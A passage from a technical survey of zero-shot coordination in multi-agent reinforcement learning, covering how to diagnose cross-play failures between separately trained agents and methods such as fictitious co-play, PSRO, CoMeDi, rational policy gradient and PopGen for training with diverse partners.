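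Other researchers have varied kitchens and partners together. You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, generated 6,000 kitchens and concentrated training on the combinations of kitchen and partner that gave the lowest scores. In five unseen kitchens, their agents worked better with a simulated human than agents trained by self-play in randomly chosen kitchens did.

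### When one failure predicts another

If agents from different seeds fail to cooperate because their experience was narrow, they may also fail when other things change. An agent that doesn't know what to do with plates on the counter will have trouble whether a partner from another run, a person or a programmer put them there. Knott and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the same change to the starting states helped with both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar partners.

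A clash of conventions is much weaker evidence that agents will fail in unfamiliar situations. The CEC agents in the foraging game lost points with new partners but handled new goal positions well. In the cat/dog game, Alice and Bob could learn to play in many differently arranged rooms and still disagree about what the light means.

Success between seeds also does not show that agents can handle other changes. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, FCP agents had small cross-play gaps, no more than 12 points in any of the four kitchens, but in Jha and colleagues' experiment, FCP agents scored nothing in new kitchens. If the agents from every run learn to keep the counters clear, pairing them with each other will not show what happens when someone leaves plates on the counters.

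Agents also need separate tests for changes to the rules. Jha and colleagues' kitchens differ in layout, but the cooks move and the pots work the same way in all of them. An agent that does well in 100 new kitchens may still have learned to come back for the soup after exactly 20 steps, and only a test with a slower pot would reveal this.

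## Finding the cause of a cross-play failure

Agents from different runs fail in the cat/dog game because their codes conflict. In the button game, they fail because Bob has never seen most of the bulbs. Both failures produce low cross-play scores, but broader experience would fix only the failure in the button game.

Gessler and colleagues distinguish three causes of a gap between self-play and cross-play:

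- *Weak runs.* Training was unstable or settled on a mediocre solution.
- *Brittleness.* A new partner's timing or route leads to states that the agent cannot handle.
- *Incompatible conventions.* Each agent relies on a convention that the other does not follow.

An engineer can look for these causes with a series of checks. Only the last two need new training.

| Check | Weak run | Brittleness | Incompatible conventions |
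|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | Low | High | High |
| Cross-play matrix | Low row or column, including the diagonal | Sometimes blocks | Usually blocks |
| Moment when the score falls | Throughout the game | After an unfamiliar state | After a signal or a shared choice |
| Original partners resume a mixed pair's game | Low | Low | Usually high |
| Relabel one agent | Little change | Sometimes recovers | Recovers if the conflict is over labels |
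| Train a new agent for the failing partner | Low if that partner is weak | High | High |
| Train one new agent for both partners | Low if either partner is weak | High | Low, unless the agent can tell them apart |

### Competence and blocks

Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation*, count a mixed pair as a failure if it scores below the lower of its two members' self-play scores. This threshold is useful because uneven skill can easily lower a mixed pair's score to the weaker agent's level, as when a fast walker has to wait for a slow one in Pathfind. A much lower score suggests another cause. The rule isn't strict, since a weak agent's original partner may have learned to work around its mistakes.

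Jeon and Kim trained eleven Rainbow agents on two-player Hanabi with the same settings. All 55 pairings counted as failures, though most scored above 10. The exceptions were the pairings with agent 7. It scored 19.58 in self-play, so weak training can't explain why it failed with all ten of the others. Bard and colleagues found that their Rainbow runs all learned much the same strategy, but an unusual run is easy to miss. If one run in eleven turns out like agent 7, a set of five runs would include none like it 62% of the time.

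In a large matrix, software can look for groups of compatible runs. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, use two methods. One clusters runs whose rows are similar, meaning that they do well and badly with the same partners. The other approximates the matrix X as

X ≈ Z W Zᵀ

Each row of Z gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a run belongs to each convention, and W lists the score each convention earns. If every run belongs fully to one convention, the formula predicts that convention's score for pairs that share it and zero for all other pairs. Both methods need the number of conventions as an input, which is hard to choose with only a few runs. The formula also assumes that agents with the same convention are compatible, which is false if the task needs a leader and a follower and both agents have learned to lead.

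Blocks show which agents work together, but not why. In the button game, each Bob succeeds only with Alices who press the button he trained on, so the runs form blocks even though their conventions don't conflict. Sriraman and colleagues define compatibility by return alone, so their methods would treat each button as a convention.

Jeon and Kim also compared the Rainbow agents' behaviour directly, by giving them the same set of about 86,000 game situations and counting how often they chose different actions. Agent 7 was again the outlier. Across the pairings, the correlation between behavioural difference and cross-play score was −0.978, though agent 7's ten pairings may account for much of it. For pairings of Rainbow agents with hand-written programs, the correlation was weaker, at −0.554.

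### The moment when the score falls

The next check is to replay a failed game and find where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which studies teams of language-model agents, looks for a "decisive error", the earliest step at which an agent's mistake caused the failure.

In a simulator, an engineer can estimate the damage at every step. Save the state after each step of a mixed game, remove the stranger, and let the original pair finish the game from there many times. If Rₜ is the reward already earned by step t and Vₜ is the average reward the original pair earns from then on, then

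Fₜ = Rₜ + Vₜ

estimates the final score if the original partner took over at step t. F begins at the original pair's usual score and ends at the score of the mixed game, so its changes add up to the points lost. A sudden fall marks a step worth examining.

Many failures can share one simple cause. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) trained a simulated robot to receive objects from a partner's hand. Its trouble with unfamiliar partners came mainly from when they started the handover, though the experiment used only two training seeds.

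Knowing the step where a run failed isn't enough to determine which agent was wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can have several plausible causes, at different steps and with different agents responsible. For example, when Alice and Bob have opposite codes, her signal and his guess are each correct under that agent's own code.

### Resuming the game with the original partner

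The same restarts can reveal brittleness. The engineer compares how well the original pair finishes games from states reached in mixed games and from states at the same stage of its own games. If the pair does well from both, unfamiliar states are probably not the problem.

*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) uses similar restarts in training, whereas the diagnostic version involves no learning. Its method trains agents to be incompatible with one another, and they can learn to recognise strangers by a "handshake" and then play badly on purpose. Starting self-play from states that mixed pairs reached discourages this, because an agent can no longer tell from such a state that its partner is a stranger.

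A low score after a restart may only mean that the mixed pair had already got into a bad position, such as a Hanabi game with one life remaining. The engineer therefore needs to know what a competent team could score from the same state.

Agents that draw conclusions from past moves are harder to test. Suppose the original Alice returns just after a stranger has switched on the light. Bob still interprets the light by his own code and guesses wrong. The restart fails because Bob and the stranger use different conventions, but the result looks like brittleness.

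### Relabelling one agent

If the task has a known symmetry, the engineer can relabel one agent and play the mixed games again. When Alice and Bob use opposite codes, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" for Bob changes their score from −10 to +10. In Hanabi, an engineer can try all 120 ways of relabelling the colours. The best of 120 noisy averages will be too high, so the chosen relabelling needs to be scored again on a fresh set of games.

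If applying a symmetry restores performance, the agents had made different choices between equivalent options, but this doesn't prove that their conventions conflict. In the button game, exchanging two buttons along with their bulbs is a symmetry, and it can make Bob succeed with a new Alice even when his only problem was lack of experience.

If relabelling the colours doesn't restore the score, a convention may still be the cause. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which no relabelling of colours would change. Muglich and colleagues consider a wider class of relabellings, based on whether they preserve expected return. Two-player Hanabi has 20 actions, so there are 190 ways to swap just two of them. Before using a relabelling of this kind, an engineer should check that applying it to both agents in the original pair leaves their score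 unchanged.

### Training a best response

If the cause is still unclear, the engineer can freeze the failing partner and train a new agent to work with it. The new agent approximates a best response, so its score is an estimate of the highest score possible with that partner. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent's score with that of an approximate best response to the same partner. A score of 7 is good if the best response scores 8, but poor if it scores 20.

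If the new agent also scores badly, the partner may be weak, or the new training may have failed. A high score shows that the partner is usable, but it doesn't show whether brittleness or a clash of conventions caused the cross-play failure. This is because Bob can learn either cat/dog code, just as he can learn to read any pair of bulbs.

Training one agent with both partners helps separate these causes. In the button game, a single Bob can score 10 with every Alice. In the cat/dog game, a Bob who faces both codes equally often and can't tell which Alice he has can't do better than bailing out for 1 point.

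Cross-play results are harder to interpret in longer games because an agent with memory can work out which convention its partner follows. Sriraman and colleagues note that an agent trained for several partners may score lower with each one than a specialist would, since it has to adapt during play. Losses concentrated in the opening moves would suggest that the agent is identifying its partner.

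### Tables of one agent's response to another

These checks can show that conventions conflict without revealing what the conventions are. Hu and colleagues looked for them by tabulating how Hanabi agents respond to each possible action by their partner. They ran 1,000 self-play games for each agent and calculated

P(a | b) = number of times a follows b / number of times b occurs

where b is the partner's action and a is the agent's next action.

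Bard and colleagues published such tables earlier. One of their agents discarded its fourth card on about 10% of turns overall, but on 37% to 45% of turns after a colour hint, depending on the colour. Two Rainbow agents from separate runs behaved much more similarly. After a hint about rank-1 cards, one played its newest card 50% of the time and the other 54%.

Hu and colleagues' tables revealed the clash mentioned earlier between the SAD agent with the best cross-play score and its worst partner. To the first agent, a hint of the fifth colour means "discard your first card", but to its partner it means "play your second card". When the first agent gives this hint, the partner plays its second card and may lose a life. When the partner gives it, the first agent discards its first card.

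A table like this averages over every situation in which a hint occurs, so an agent that gives a hint one meaning early in the game and another later would look inconsistent. The table also covers only the next action, so it misses delayed responses. And an agent may play a card after a hint without following a convention, because the hint's literal information is enough to identify the card. To test a suspected convention, an engineer can override the agent's response to that hint in mixed games and see whether the score improves.

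### Measuring conventions in Hanabi

As described earlier, Fukushima and Puphal compare how often Hanabi plays fail with how often the literal hints and visible cards predict that they should. Their study of October 2026 treats a convention as a regularity that gives an action meaning beyond its direct effect. It calls the difference in failure rates the "convention gap", a measure that Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, had introduced a month before:

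convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

Suppose hints show that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or blue 4 is playable. If eight unseen cards fit the hints and three of them are playable, the predicted chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players failed only 20% of the time in such cases, their convention gap would be 42.5 percentage points.

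Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the game record, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

The October study compared 425 human games from an online platform with games by agents trained through off-belief learning, from level 1, which reads past actions literally, to level 5, which can infer the most from them. Humans had a gap of 26.2 points and level-5 agents 21.7. These averages are fairly similar, but the two groups differed greatly in one kind of play, where a player hints about one card to get the partner to play another. Humans made 193 plays of cards that no hint had touched, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. Based on the literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did. Level-5 agents rarely made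 such plays. The platform's community teaches its conventions, so casual players may behave differently.

To find differences like this, Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays by six features:

- the partner's previous action
- how the hint related to the stacks on the table
- which kinds of hint had touched the card, and in what order
- how long ago the last such hint was
- whether the card was the newest in the hand
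- how many hint tokens remained

The features produced 303 to 374 combinations at each level. The researchers used half the games to define categories and the other half to measure them. The minimum number of plays for a combination to become its own category ranged from 52 to 139 across levels, and the researchers merged rarer combinations. Level 5 had 105 categories after merging.

They then compared five training seeds at each of levels 2 to 5, looking at the ten categories with the largest gaps at each level. In 18 of these 40 categories, the seeds differed by more than the limited number of games could explain. The differences were small in common categories, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.9 points after allowing for sampling noise. All the large differences occurred in categories that made up at most 0.87% of plays. These were the widest:

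| Level | Kind of play | Lowest gap among seeds | Highest gap among seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Colour-hinted card, after the partner discards | 13.9 | 44.8 |
| 4 | Card that no hint has touched | 18.1 | 47.8 |
| 5 | Card with repeated colour hints | 31.5 | 52.4 |

Agents made about 25 plays per game, so a category with 0.87% of plays comes up roughly once in five games. If the agents disagreed and lost one point each time, the average score would fall by about 0.2. When Fukushima and Puphal paired agents from different levels between 2 and 5, using every combination of seeds, average scores already varied by about that much, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.35. The overall convention gap is no more sensitive, since even the 31-percentage-point difference at level 3 would change it by less than 0.3 percentage points.

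Opposite errors can also cancel out. When level-1 agents played with level-5 partners, their overall gap was 0.1 points. On cards that no hint had touched, the gap was −19.5 points, meaning they failed far more often than predicted. Small positive gaps on other cards offset this.

Two runs could have similar gaps but incompatible conventions, since they could depend equally on opposite codes. A breakdown by category can show where a mixed pair fails. Level-5 agents normally failed on about 1% of the cards they played right after a colour hint. When the hint came from a level-1 partner, they failed on 13.3%, apparently because they interpreted it using a convention the partner didn't follow.

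### A failure worked through

Imagine a warehouse with two robots, a spotter and a carrier. Each game has 20 parcels, and only the spotter sees whether a parcel belongs in the red bay or the blue bay. The spotter flashes a left or right lamp, and the carrier chooses a bay. A correct delivery earns 1 point, while a wrong parcel comes back onto the floor. The bays are otherwise interchangeable. Four training runs give these scores:

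| | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Carrier 3 | Carrier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotter 1** | 19 | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| **Spotter 2** | 18 | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| **Spotter 3** | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| **Spotter 4** | 18 | 17 | 0 | 8 |

The self-play average is 16 and the cross-play average 7.25. The engineer proceeds as follows:

1. **Check competence.** Run 4 scores only 8 in self-play. Its spotter does well with carriers 1 and 2, so the weak agent is carrier 4. Leaving out run 4 widens the gap from 8.75 to 12.7 points, so this weakness is not the main cause.
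2. **Look for blocks.** Runs 1 and 2 work together. Run 3 is competent but works with no other run.
3. **Find the moment.** In games between spotter 3 and carrier 1, the first five parcels go to the wrong bay. The carrier then stops in front of the heap of returned parcels.
4. **Restart.** Spotter 1 takes over after those five parcels. Carrier 1 delivers only 4 of the remaining 15 correctly, compared with 14 from the same stage of its usual games. A carrier trained in cluttered warehouses delivers 14 from the mixed states, so the heap is manageable and carrier 1 is brittle.
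5. **Relabel.** Exchanging red and blue for carrier 1 raises its score with spotter 3 from 0 to 18. The heap never forms.
6. **Tabulate responses.** After a left flash, carrier 1 goes to the red bay 95% of the time and carrier 3 only 5%. The codes are opposite.
7. **Train best responses.** A new carrier scores 19 with spotter 3, so that spotter is usable. A carrier without memory that trains with spotters 1 and 3 averages only 10, because it can follow just one code. With memory, a carrier averages about 18.5. It guesses where the first parcel goes, sees whether the parcel comes back, and then knows the code.

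The opposite codes started this failure, and brittleness made it worse. Training carrier 1 to handle clutter would add only about 1 point with spotter 3, because it would still choose the wrong bay for nearly every parcel. Correcting the code would add 18 points, but the carrier would still be unable to work if parcels ended up on the floor for some other reason.

### When the causes overlap

The causes of failure in a mixed game don't always account for separate shares of the lost points. If a carrier needs both the right code and practice with clutter to deliver anything, repairing only one problem recovers no points, while repairing both restores the whole score. An engineer should therefore test repairs together as well as separately.

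Whether a failure counts as brittleness or a conflict of conventions sometimes depends on which repair is available. Two Overcooked agents may block each other because one goes clockwise and the other counterclockwise. This looks like a conflict of conventions, because sharing a direction would prevent it. But it could also be called brittleness, because the agents would not need to agree on a direction if either had learned to turn round when it met another coming the other way.

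## Training with partners from many seeds

A cook that always goes clockwise could learn to turn round when someone comes the other way, but not from a self-play partner that also goes clockwise. It needs to practise with partners that behave differently, and the easiest way to get them is from other training runs.

Agents from runs with different seeds can also serve as training partners for a single agent, with the aim that it learns to work with all of them. Cross-play testing, by contrast, pairs agents from different runs only after training. Because the single agent has trained with these partners, its scores with them are weak evidence of how well it would do with new ones.

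### The basic algorithm

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Train K agents by self-play in separate runs that differ only in seed.
2. Freeze these agents, so that they stop learning.
3. Train a new agent, giving it a random partner from this pool in each game.
4. Test the new agent with held-out partners from fresh seeds.

If π₁ to π_K are the frozen policies, step 3 looks for the policy π that maximises

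1/K × (J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, π_K))

which is a best response to the whole pool. If the partners kept learning, they could adapt to the new agent, and the group might settle on one convention, much as a self-play pair does.

The new agent can adapt to its partner only if it can observe what the partner does. It can't do this in the lever game, where each player pulls one lever once. Its best response is to pull the lever that partners in the pool pull most often, which matches a new self-play partner only one time in nine. Training also steers the agent away from the odd lever, because no partner in the pool pulls it.

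Now suppose the players pull levers ten times in a row and see each other's choices, and every frozen partner keeps to one lever. The new agent can guess once and then copy its partner, averaging about 9.1 points out of 10. But if two agents trained this way meet and each copies the other's last lever, they swap levers every turn and never match unless they started on the same one, so they average only 1.1 points. An agent can therefore do very well with held-out self-play partners and still fail with another agent trained by the same method.

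Testing for that second failure means repeating the whole procedure with a new pool each time, since two agents that trained with the same pool might work together only because they had the same partners. Five independent repeats with 32 partners each would take 160 self-play runs to train the partners, plus five runs to train the final agents.

### Adding partners in stages

The partners don't all have to come from ordinary self-play. Lanctot and colleagues, who measured the losses in laser tag, proposed a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds up a set of policies for each player. An "oracle" is a newly trained best response. With two players, it works like this:

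1. Give each player a single policy that acts at random.
2. Play every policy of one player with every policy of the other, and record the average scores in a table.
3. Use the table to calculate a meta-strategy for each player, meaning a probability for each of its policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player, with partners drawn from the other player's meta-strategy.
5. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2.

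Several older methods are special cases of this procedure. If the meta-strategy gives every earlier policy the same probability, the procedure is fictitious play, a classic method from game theory. If the meta-strategy puts all the probability on the policy that is still learning, the procedure is independent learning.

Another option is to use an equilibrium of the table, but Lanctot and colleagues warn that the new policies could then over-fit to that equilibrium. They therefore keep every policy in the mixture with at least a small probability. In one version, a policy's probability x changes at the rate

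x × (the policy's average score − the mixture's average score)

and the program raises any probability that falls below the minimum. Successful policies become more common, but the others never disappear.

PSRO is slow because each new policy may have to relearn basic skills from scratch. The table also grows quickly, reaching Kⁿ entries for n players with K policies each. Lanctot and colleagues therefore developed a parallel version, the deep cognitive hierarchy. It fixes the number of levels in advance and trains all of them at once. Level 0 acts at random, and each higher level trains with a mixture of the other player's policies from its own level and below. The copies it trains with are slightly out of date, but the program no longer needs the full table.

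With ten levels, the hierarchy greatly reduced the proportional loss in laser tag:

| Game | Same run, independent learners | Same run, hierarchy | Different runs, hierarchy | Loss, independent learners | Loss, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 27.00 | 23.45 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
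| Gathering | 147.34 | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 90.15 | 91.49 | 2.2% | below 0 |

(The paper gives 8.2% for the middle map, although its two averages work out to 13.1%.)

Training with the hierarchy usually lowered the score with the original partner. The score fell by about 7% on the smallest and largest laser tag maps, though it rose on the middle one. It also fell by 17% in Pathfind, where there was little to fix because the partner's training run had hardly mattered.

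Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. These agents drew a policy from their mixture for each game. Using only the top-level policy instead raised the loss to 14.7% on the smallest map and 27% on the middle one, but lowered it to 11.8% on the largest.

Starting every hierarchy from the same random partner may help to keep separate runs alike, but only if the best reply to that partner is much the same in every run. In the lever game, nine levers tie for best reply, because each earns 0.1 on average with a random partner and the odd lever earns 0.09. Separate hierarchies would therefore pick different levers at level 1 and build on them. The researchers who devised other-play had tried both level-by-level training and populations of agents in Hanabi, but neither produced high cross-play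 scores. They noted afterwards that such methods were bound to fail in the lever game.

### Fictitious co-play

Fictitious co-play (FCP) follows the basic algorithm but adds earlier versions of each partner. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents for Overcooked and saved each one before training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end of training. A new agent then trained with all 96 as partners. The different seeds were meant to produce partners with different conventions, and the earlier versions were meant to add partners with different levels of skill. Saving the earlier versions requires no extra training.

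The researchers removed or added parts of this design to find out which ones mattered. They counted soups delivered in games of 540 steps, averaged over five kitchens and five seeds of the final agent:

| Test partner | FCP | Finished partners only | FCP, varied networks | Finished partners only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model imitating humans | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
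| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Including earlier versions of the partners in training made far more difference than any other change. An agent trained with 32 fully trained partners but not their earlier versions delivered fewer than half as many soups with the human model as an agent trained with both. Varying the size of the partners' networks and whether they had memory helped only when the earlier versions were left out.

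Two of the three tests favour FCP because their partners are similar to those it trained with. The untrained test partners closely resemble the untrained third of its pool, and 40 of the 60 "new self-play agents" were also untrained or half-trained. The human model is a fairer test, since no agent in the table had trained with it, and the difference there is still large. This is probably because training with less skilled partners exposes the final agent to more states. Finished agents keep to narrow routines, whereas half-trained partners get in the way and leave things in odd places, so the final agent learns to handle those situations.

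Strouse and colleagues also compared FCP with training 32 agents together in random pairs. FCP did better with all three groups of test partners, and later with people. The agents that trained together had as many partners as FCP, but those partners could adapt to one another and become more alike.

### When seeds repeat each other

A larger pool is useful only if it adds partners that behave differently. With the human model, Strouse and colleagues found that deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 seeds to 9.1 with 8, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32. Pools of 64 and 128 gave 10.4 and 10.8, no clear improvement given how much the final agents varied. The researchers warn that more complex games might need unrealistically large pools.

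The arithmetic supports them. If each seed is equally likely to settle on any of n conventions, a pool of K seeds contains on average

n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)ᴷ)

different ones. For Hanabi's 120 colour codes, 32 seeds would cover about 28. Rare conventions are also a problem in simpler games, since a convention that 1% of runs learn would be missing from a pool of 32 about 72% of the time. Even if the pool contains a rare convention, the agent has little reason to learn it. A convention used by one partner in 32 accounts for only 1/32 of the average that training maximises.

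Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, counted the conventions in small pools of agents. In one task, two agents earn a reward by meeting at any of four equivalent landmarks. The researchers trained five pools of four self-play agents and recorded the landmark where each agent usually met a copy of itself. The pools covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. One pool covered all four, while in another every agent usually met its copy at the west landmark.

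Chance alone would produce almost the same result that Teiletche and colleagues describe as a collapse in diversity. If each seed were equally likely to lead to any landmark, four independent seeds would cover 2.73 landmarks on average, and the chance that at least one of five such pools would have all its agents at the same landmark is about 8%. The seeds may therefore have had no bias towards particular landmarks. Either way, four seeds are too few, since even without bias a pool would need 16 for a 95% chance of covering all four landmarks.

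The partners in the Overcooked pools mostly handle onions, and adding more seeds might not change that. Across 20 self-play agents, 80% of the recorded steps in making soup were fetching onions or putting them in the pot. Only 3% were taking soup out, and serving rounded to 0% for every agent. An agent that trains with them has little reason to learn to fetch onions, because they already do it. Adding earlier versions of these partners doesn't help, because they also fetch onions, just less skillfully.

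### Conflicting codes in OvercookedV2

In the standard kitchens, FCP agents cooperate fairly well across seeds. As described earlier, they lost at most 12 points with partners from other runs in four of them. The kitchens of OvercookedV2, where only one cook knows the recipe, are much harder. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reprints the FCP results that Gessler and colleagues obtained there with ten seeds:

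| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: cross-play | FCP: self-play | FCP: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 22 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 45 | 13 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 64 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 86 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | 35 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | 95 | 23 |

These scores are low, but FCP did best in the last four kitchens among the four reinforcement learning methods compared. The others included other-play and the mixed starting states from the earlier experiment. In the two Demo Cook kitchens, FCP did worst.

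A score near zero can mean that the cooks deliver very little. The penalty for a wrong dish equals the reward for a correct one, so a cook who guesses between two equally likely recipes averages zero. If the partners in a pool use conflicting signals, an agent that can't work out which code its partner follows scores no higher on average by delivering than by standing still.

FCP also scored only 22 to 95 in self-play, compared with 145 to 195 for ordinary self-play agents. Part of the reason may be that FCP agents, like the agents that copy each other's levers, learn to follow partners with fixed habits, and so have nothing to follow when neither cook has one.

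### Rewarding incompatibility

Researchers can reward partners for differing from one another rather than rely on random seeds to make them differ. An obvious way is to reward them for choosing different actions, but many differences in action don't affect coordination. For example, two cooks may take different routes to the same onions and still work perfectly with each other's partners.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, use cross-play itself as the measure. Their method, CoMeDi, trains partners one after another. If π* is the earlier partner that works best with the new policy π, then the basic idea is to maximise

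J(π, π) − α × J(π, π*)

where α sets how strongly to penalise compatibility. A new partner that works well with an old one adds little to the pool, while one that succeeds only with its own copy must be doing something different.

One test of the cross-play penalty used a game where two players choose left or right several times without seeing each other's moves. Many compatible policies lead to one prize, but only one joint policy leads to the other. Rewarding agents for taking different actions tends to produce several ways of reaching the same prize. With the cross-play penalty, the second agent consistently found the other prize across ten repetitions.

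Agents can also satisfy the penalty through the handshakes mentioned earlier. In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, a cook puts a plate in a strange place at the start of the game. Its own copy has learned to pick the plate up, but a stranger leaves it there, and the cook then stops working because a low score with a stranger is rewarded. The trick barely lowers the self-play score. It makes the two policies look incompatible even if they would otherwise cook identically, and an agent that trains with such a partner learns nothing useful about real partners.

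### Making sabotage costly

CoMeDi discourages handshakes with what Sarkar and colleagues call mixed-play. For a random number of steps, the program draws each player's moves from either self-play or cross-play, and the agent doesn't learn from this part. The game then continues as ordinary self-play, and the agent learns from the rewards. If J_M is the average return after the switch, the full objective is

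J(π, π) − α × J(π, π*) + β × J_M(π, π*)

A misplaced plate no longer proves that the agent's current partner is a stranger, because a copy of the agent may have taken over since the plate was misplaced. If the agent gives up whenever it sees the plate, it loses reward in mixed-play. *ADVERSITY*, an earlier method for Hanabi, also makes strangers hard to recognise, but it relies on hidden cards, so it wouldn't work in a kitchen where both cooks see everything.

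The weight β has to be neither too low nor too high. Sarkar and colleagues demonstrated this on a line of five squares, where two players must both move at every step and score by landing on the same square. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. After training one agent by self-play, they trained a second to be incompatible with it:

| β | Self-play | Cross-play with the first agent | Cross-play games where a player steps off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
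|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, players sometimes stepped off the line in cross-play, which no sensible partner would do. At β = 0.5, the second agent played perfectly with a copy of itself and still differed from the first agent. At β = 1, it made the same moves as the first agent in about a quarter of their games.

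Mixed-play can also exclude partners that a pool should contain. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) used a kitchen where cooks could make onion soup or tomato soup. If one player starts an onion soup and the other adds tomatoes, they may be unable to recover. Both recipes are reasonable, but mixed-play penalises a partner that fails after the ingredients are mixed. The CoMeDi pool contained no tomato cooks, and agents that trained with it did poorly with people.

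### Requiring partners to be rational

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show that sabotage doesn't even require recognising a stranger. In their example, the first player chooses A or B and the second chooses C, D or E:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The natural pair of conventions is A with C and B with E. Each earns 1, and mixing them earns 0. If the second player in the first pair switches from C to D, the pair's own score drops to 0.9, while its average cross-play score drops from 0 to −0.5 because B with D earns −1. Any method that penalizes cross-play scores with more than a fifth of the weight it gives self-play will select D, even though D is worse than C whichever action the partner chooses. Mixed-play can't prevent the switch because the game ends after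 one move, leaving no later state to recover from.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require every policy in the pool to be a best response to at least one possible partner. C is the best response to A, and E is the best response to B, but D is not a best response to any partner, so the rule excludes it.

They enforce the rule by giving each agent in the pool a special training partner, a "manipulator". The agent only tries to earn as much as possible with its manipulator, so it has no reason to sabotage anything. The manipulator tries to influence what the agent learns, so that agents in the pool do well with their own copies and badly with each other. If θ stands for the agent's network weights and ω for the manipulator's, one round of training (leaving out step sizes) is

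θ′ = θ + gradient of J(θ, ω) with respect to θ

ω′ = ω + gradient of O(θ′) with respect to ω

where O rewards self-play and penalises cross-play within the pool. The manipulator calculates how a change in its own behaviour would alter the agent's next learning step, and how that step would alter O. After training, the researchers throw the manipulators away.

An agent trained only with its manipulator might fail with other partners just because they were unfamiliar. To avoid this, each agent also plays a small share of its training games with the other agents in the pool. If the share is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

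In Overcooked's Cramped Room, the three methods gave very different results:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play penalty alone | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

Agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plates so that their partner couldn't finish a soup. Mixed-play evidently had not prevented sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues conclude from the last row that Cramped Room allows few really incompatible strategies.

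A second experiment in the same kitchen complicates that conclusion. The researchers froze an ordinary self-play agent and used a manipulator to find a rational partner that would do badly with it. The pair scored 4.6, although the frozen agent scored 240 when paired with itself. The frozen agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the new partner went counterclockwise. Sensible habits can therefore clash even in Cramped Room, but the agents trained with rational policy gradient had learned to work with each other's habits.

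Agents trained with the diversity method were less robust when they could not see their partner. Lauffer and colleagues tested them in a game where two players try to collect coins of the same colour, hid the players' positions from each other, and searched for rational partners with whom the agents scored poorly. The agents scored 0.98 in training but 0.25 with the worst of these partners, little better than the 0.16 of ordinary self-play agents. Another version of rational policy gradient, which trained an agent directly with such partners, scored 0.84.

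The method trains about six times slower than self-play, even with only two agents in the pool. It also needs large batches of games, because estimates of how one agent affects another's learning are noisy. It is meant to make each agent a best response to its manipulator, but there is no proof that it does.

### Writing partners instead of training them

PopGen gets its variety of partners from a language model instead of from seeds. The model reads a description of the task and suggests many styles of play, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot. It then selects the best suggestions and writes a program for each. A second model checks recordings of each program's play against its description, and the first model revises the code if they don't match. The finished programs matched their descriptions in 66% of recorded games on average, compared with 43% for partners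 trained on reward functions that a language model had written.

The final agent trains with four of these programs and plays more often with the ones it finds difficult. The partner it does worst with appears in 40% of games, and the one it does best with appears in 10%. This weighting counters a weakness of using a plain average, which lets an agent neglect a partner it finds hard.

Teiletche and colleagues tested the agents with four hand-written partners in each of four tasks. The table shows the average score, followed by the score with the worst partner:

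| Task | Self-play pool | FCP | CoMeDi | PopGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.01 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.00 | 1.56 / 1.40 | 1.70 / 1.41 |
| Foraging | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.59 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.76 |
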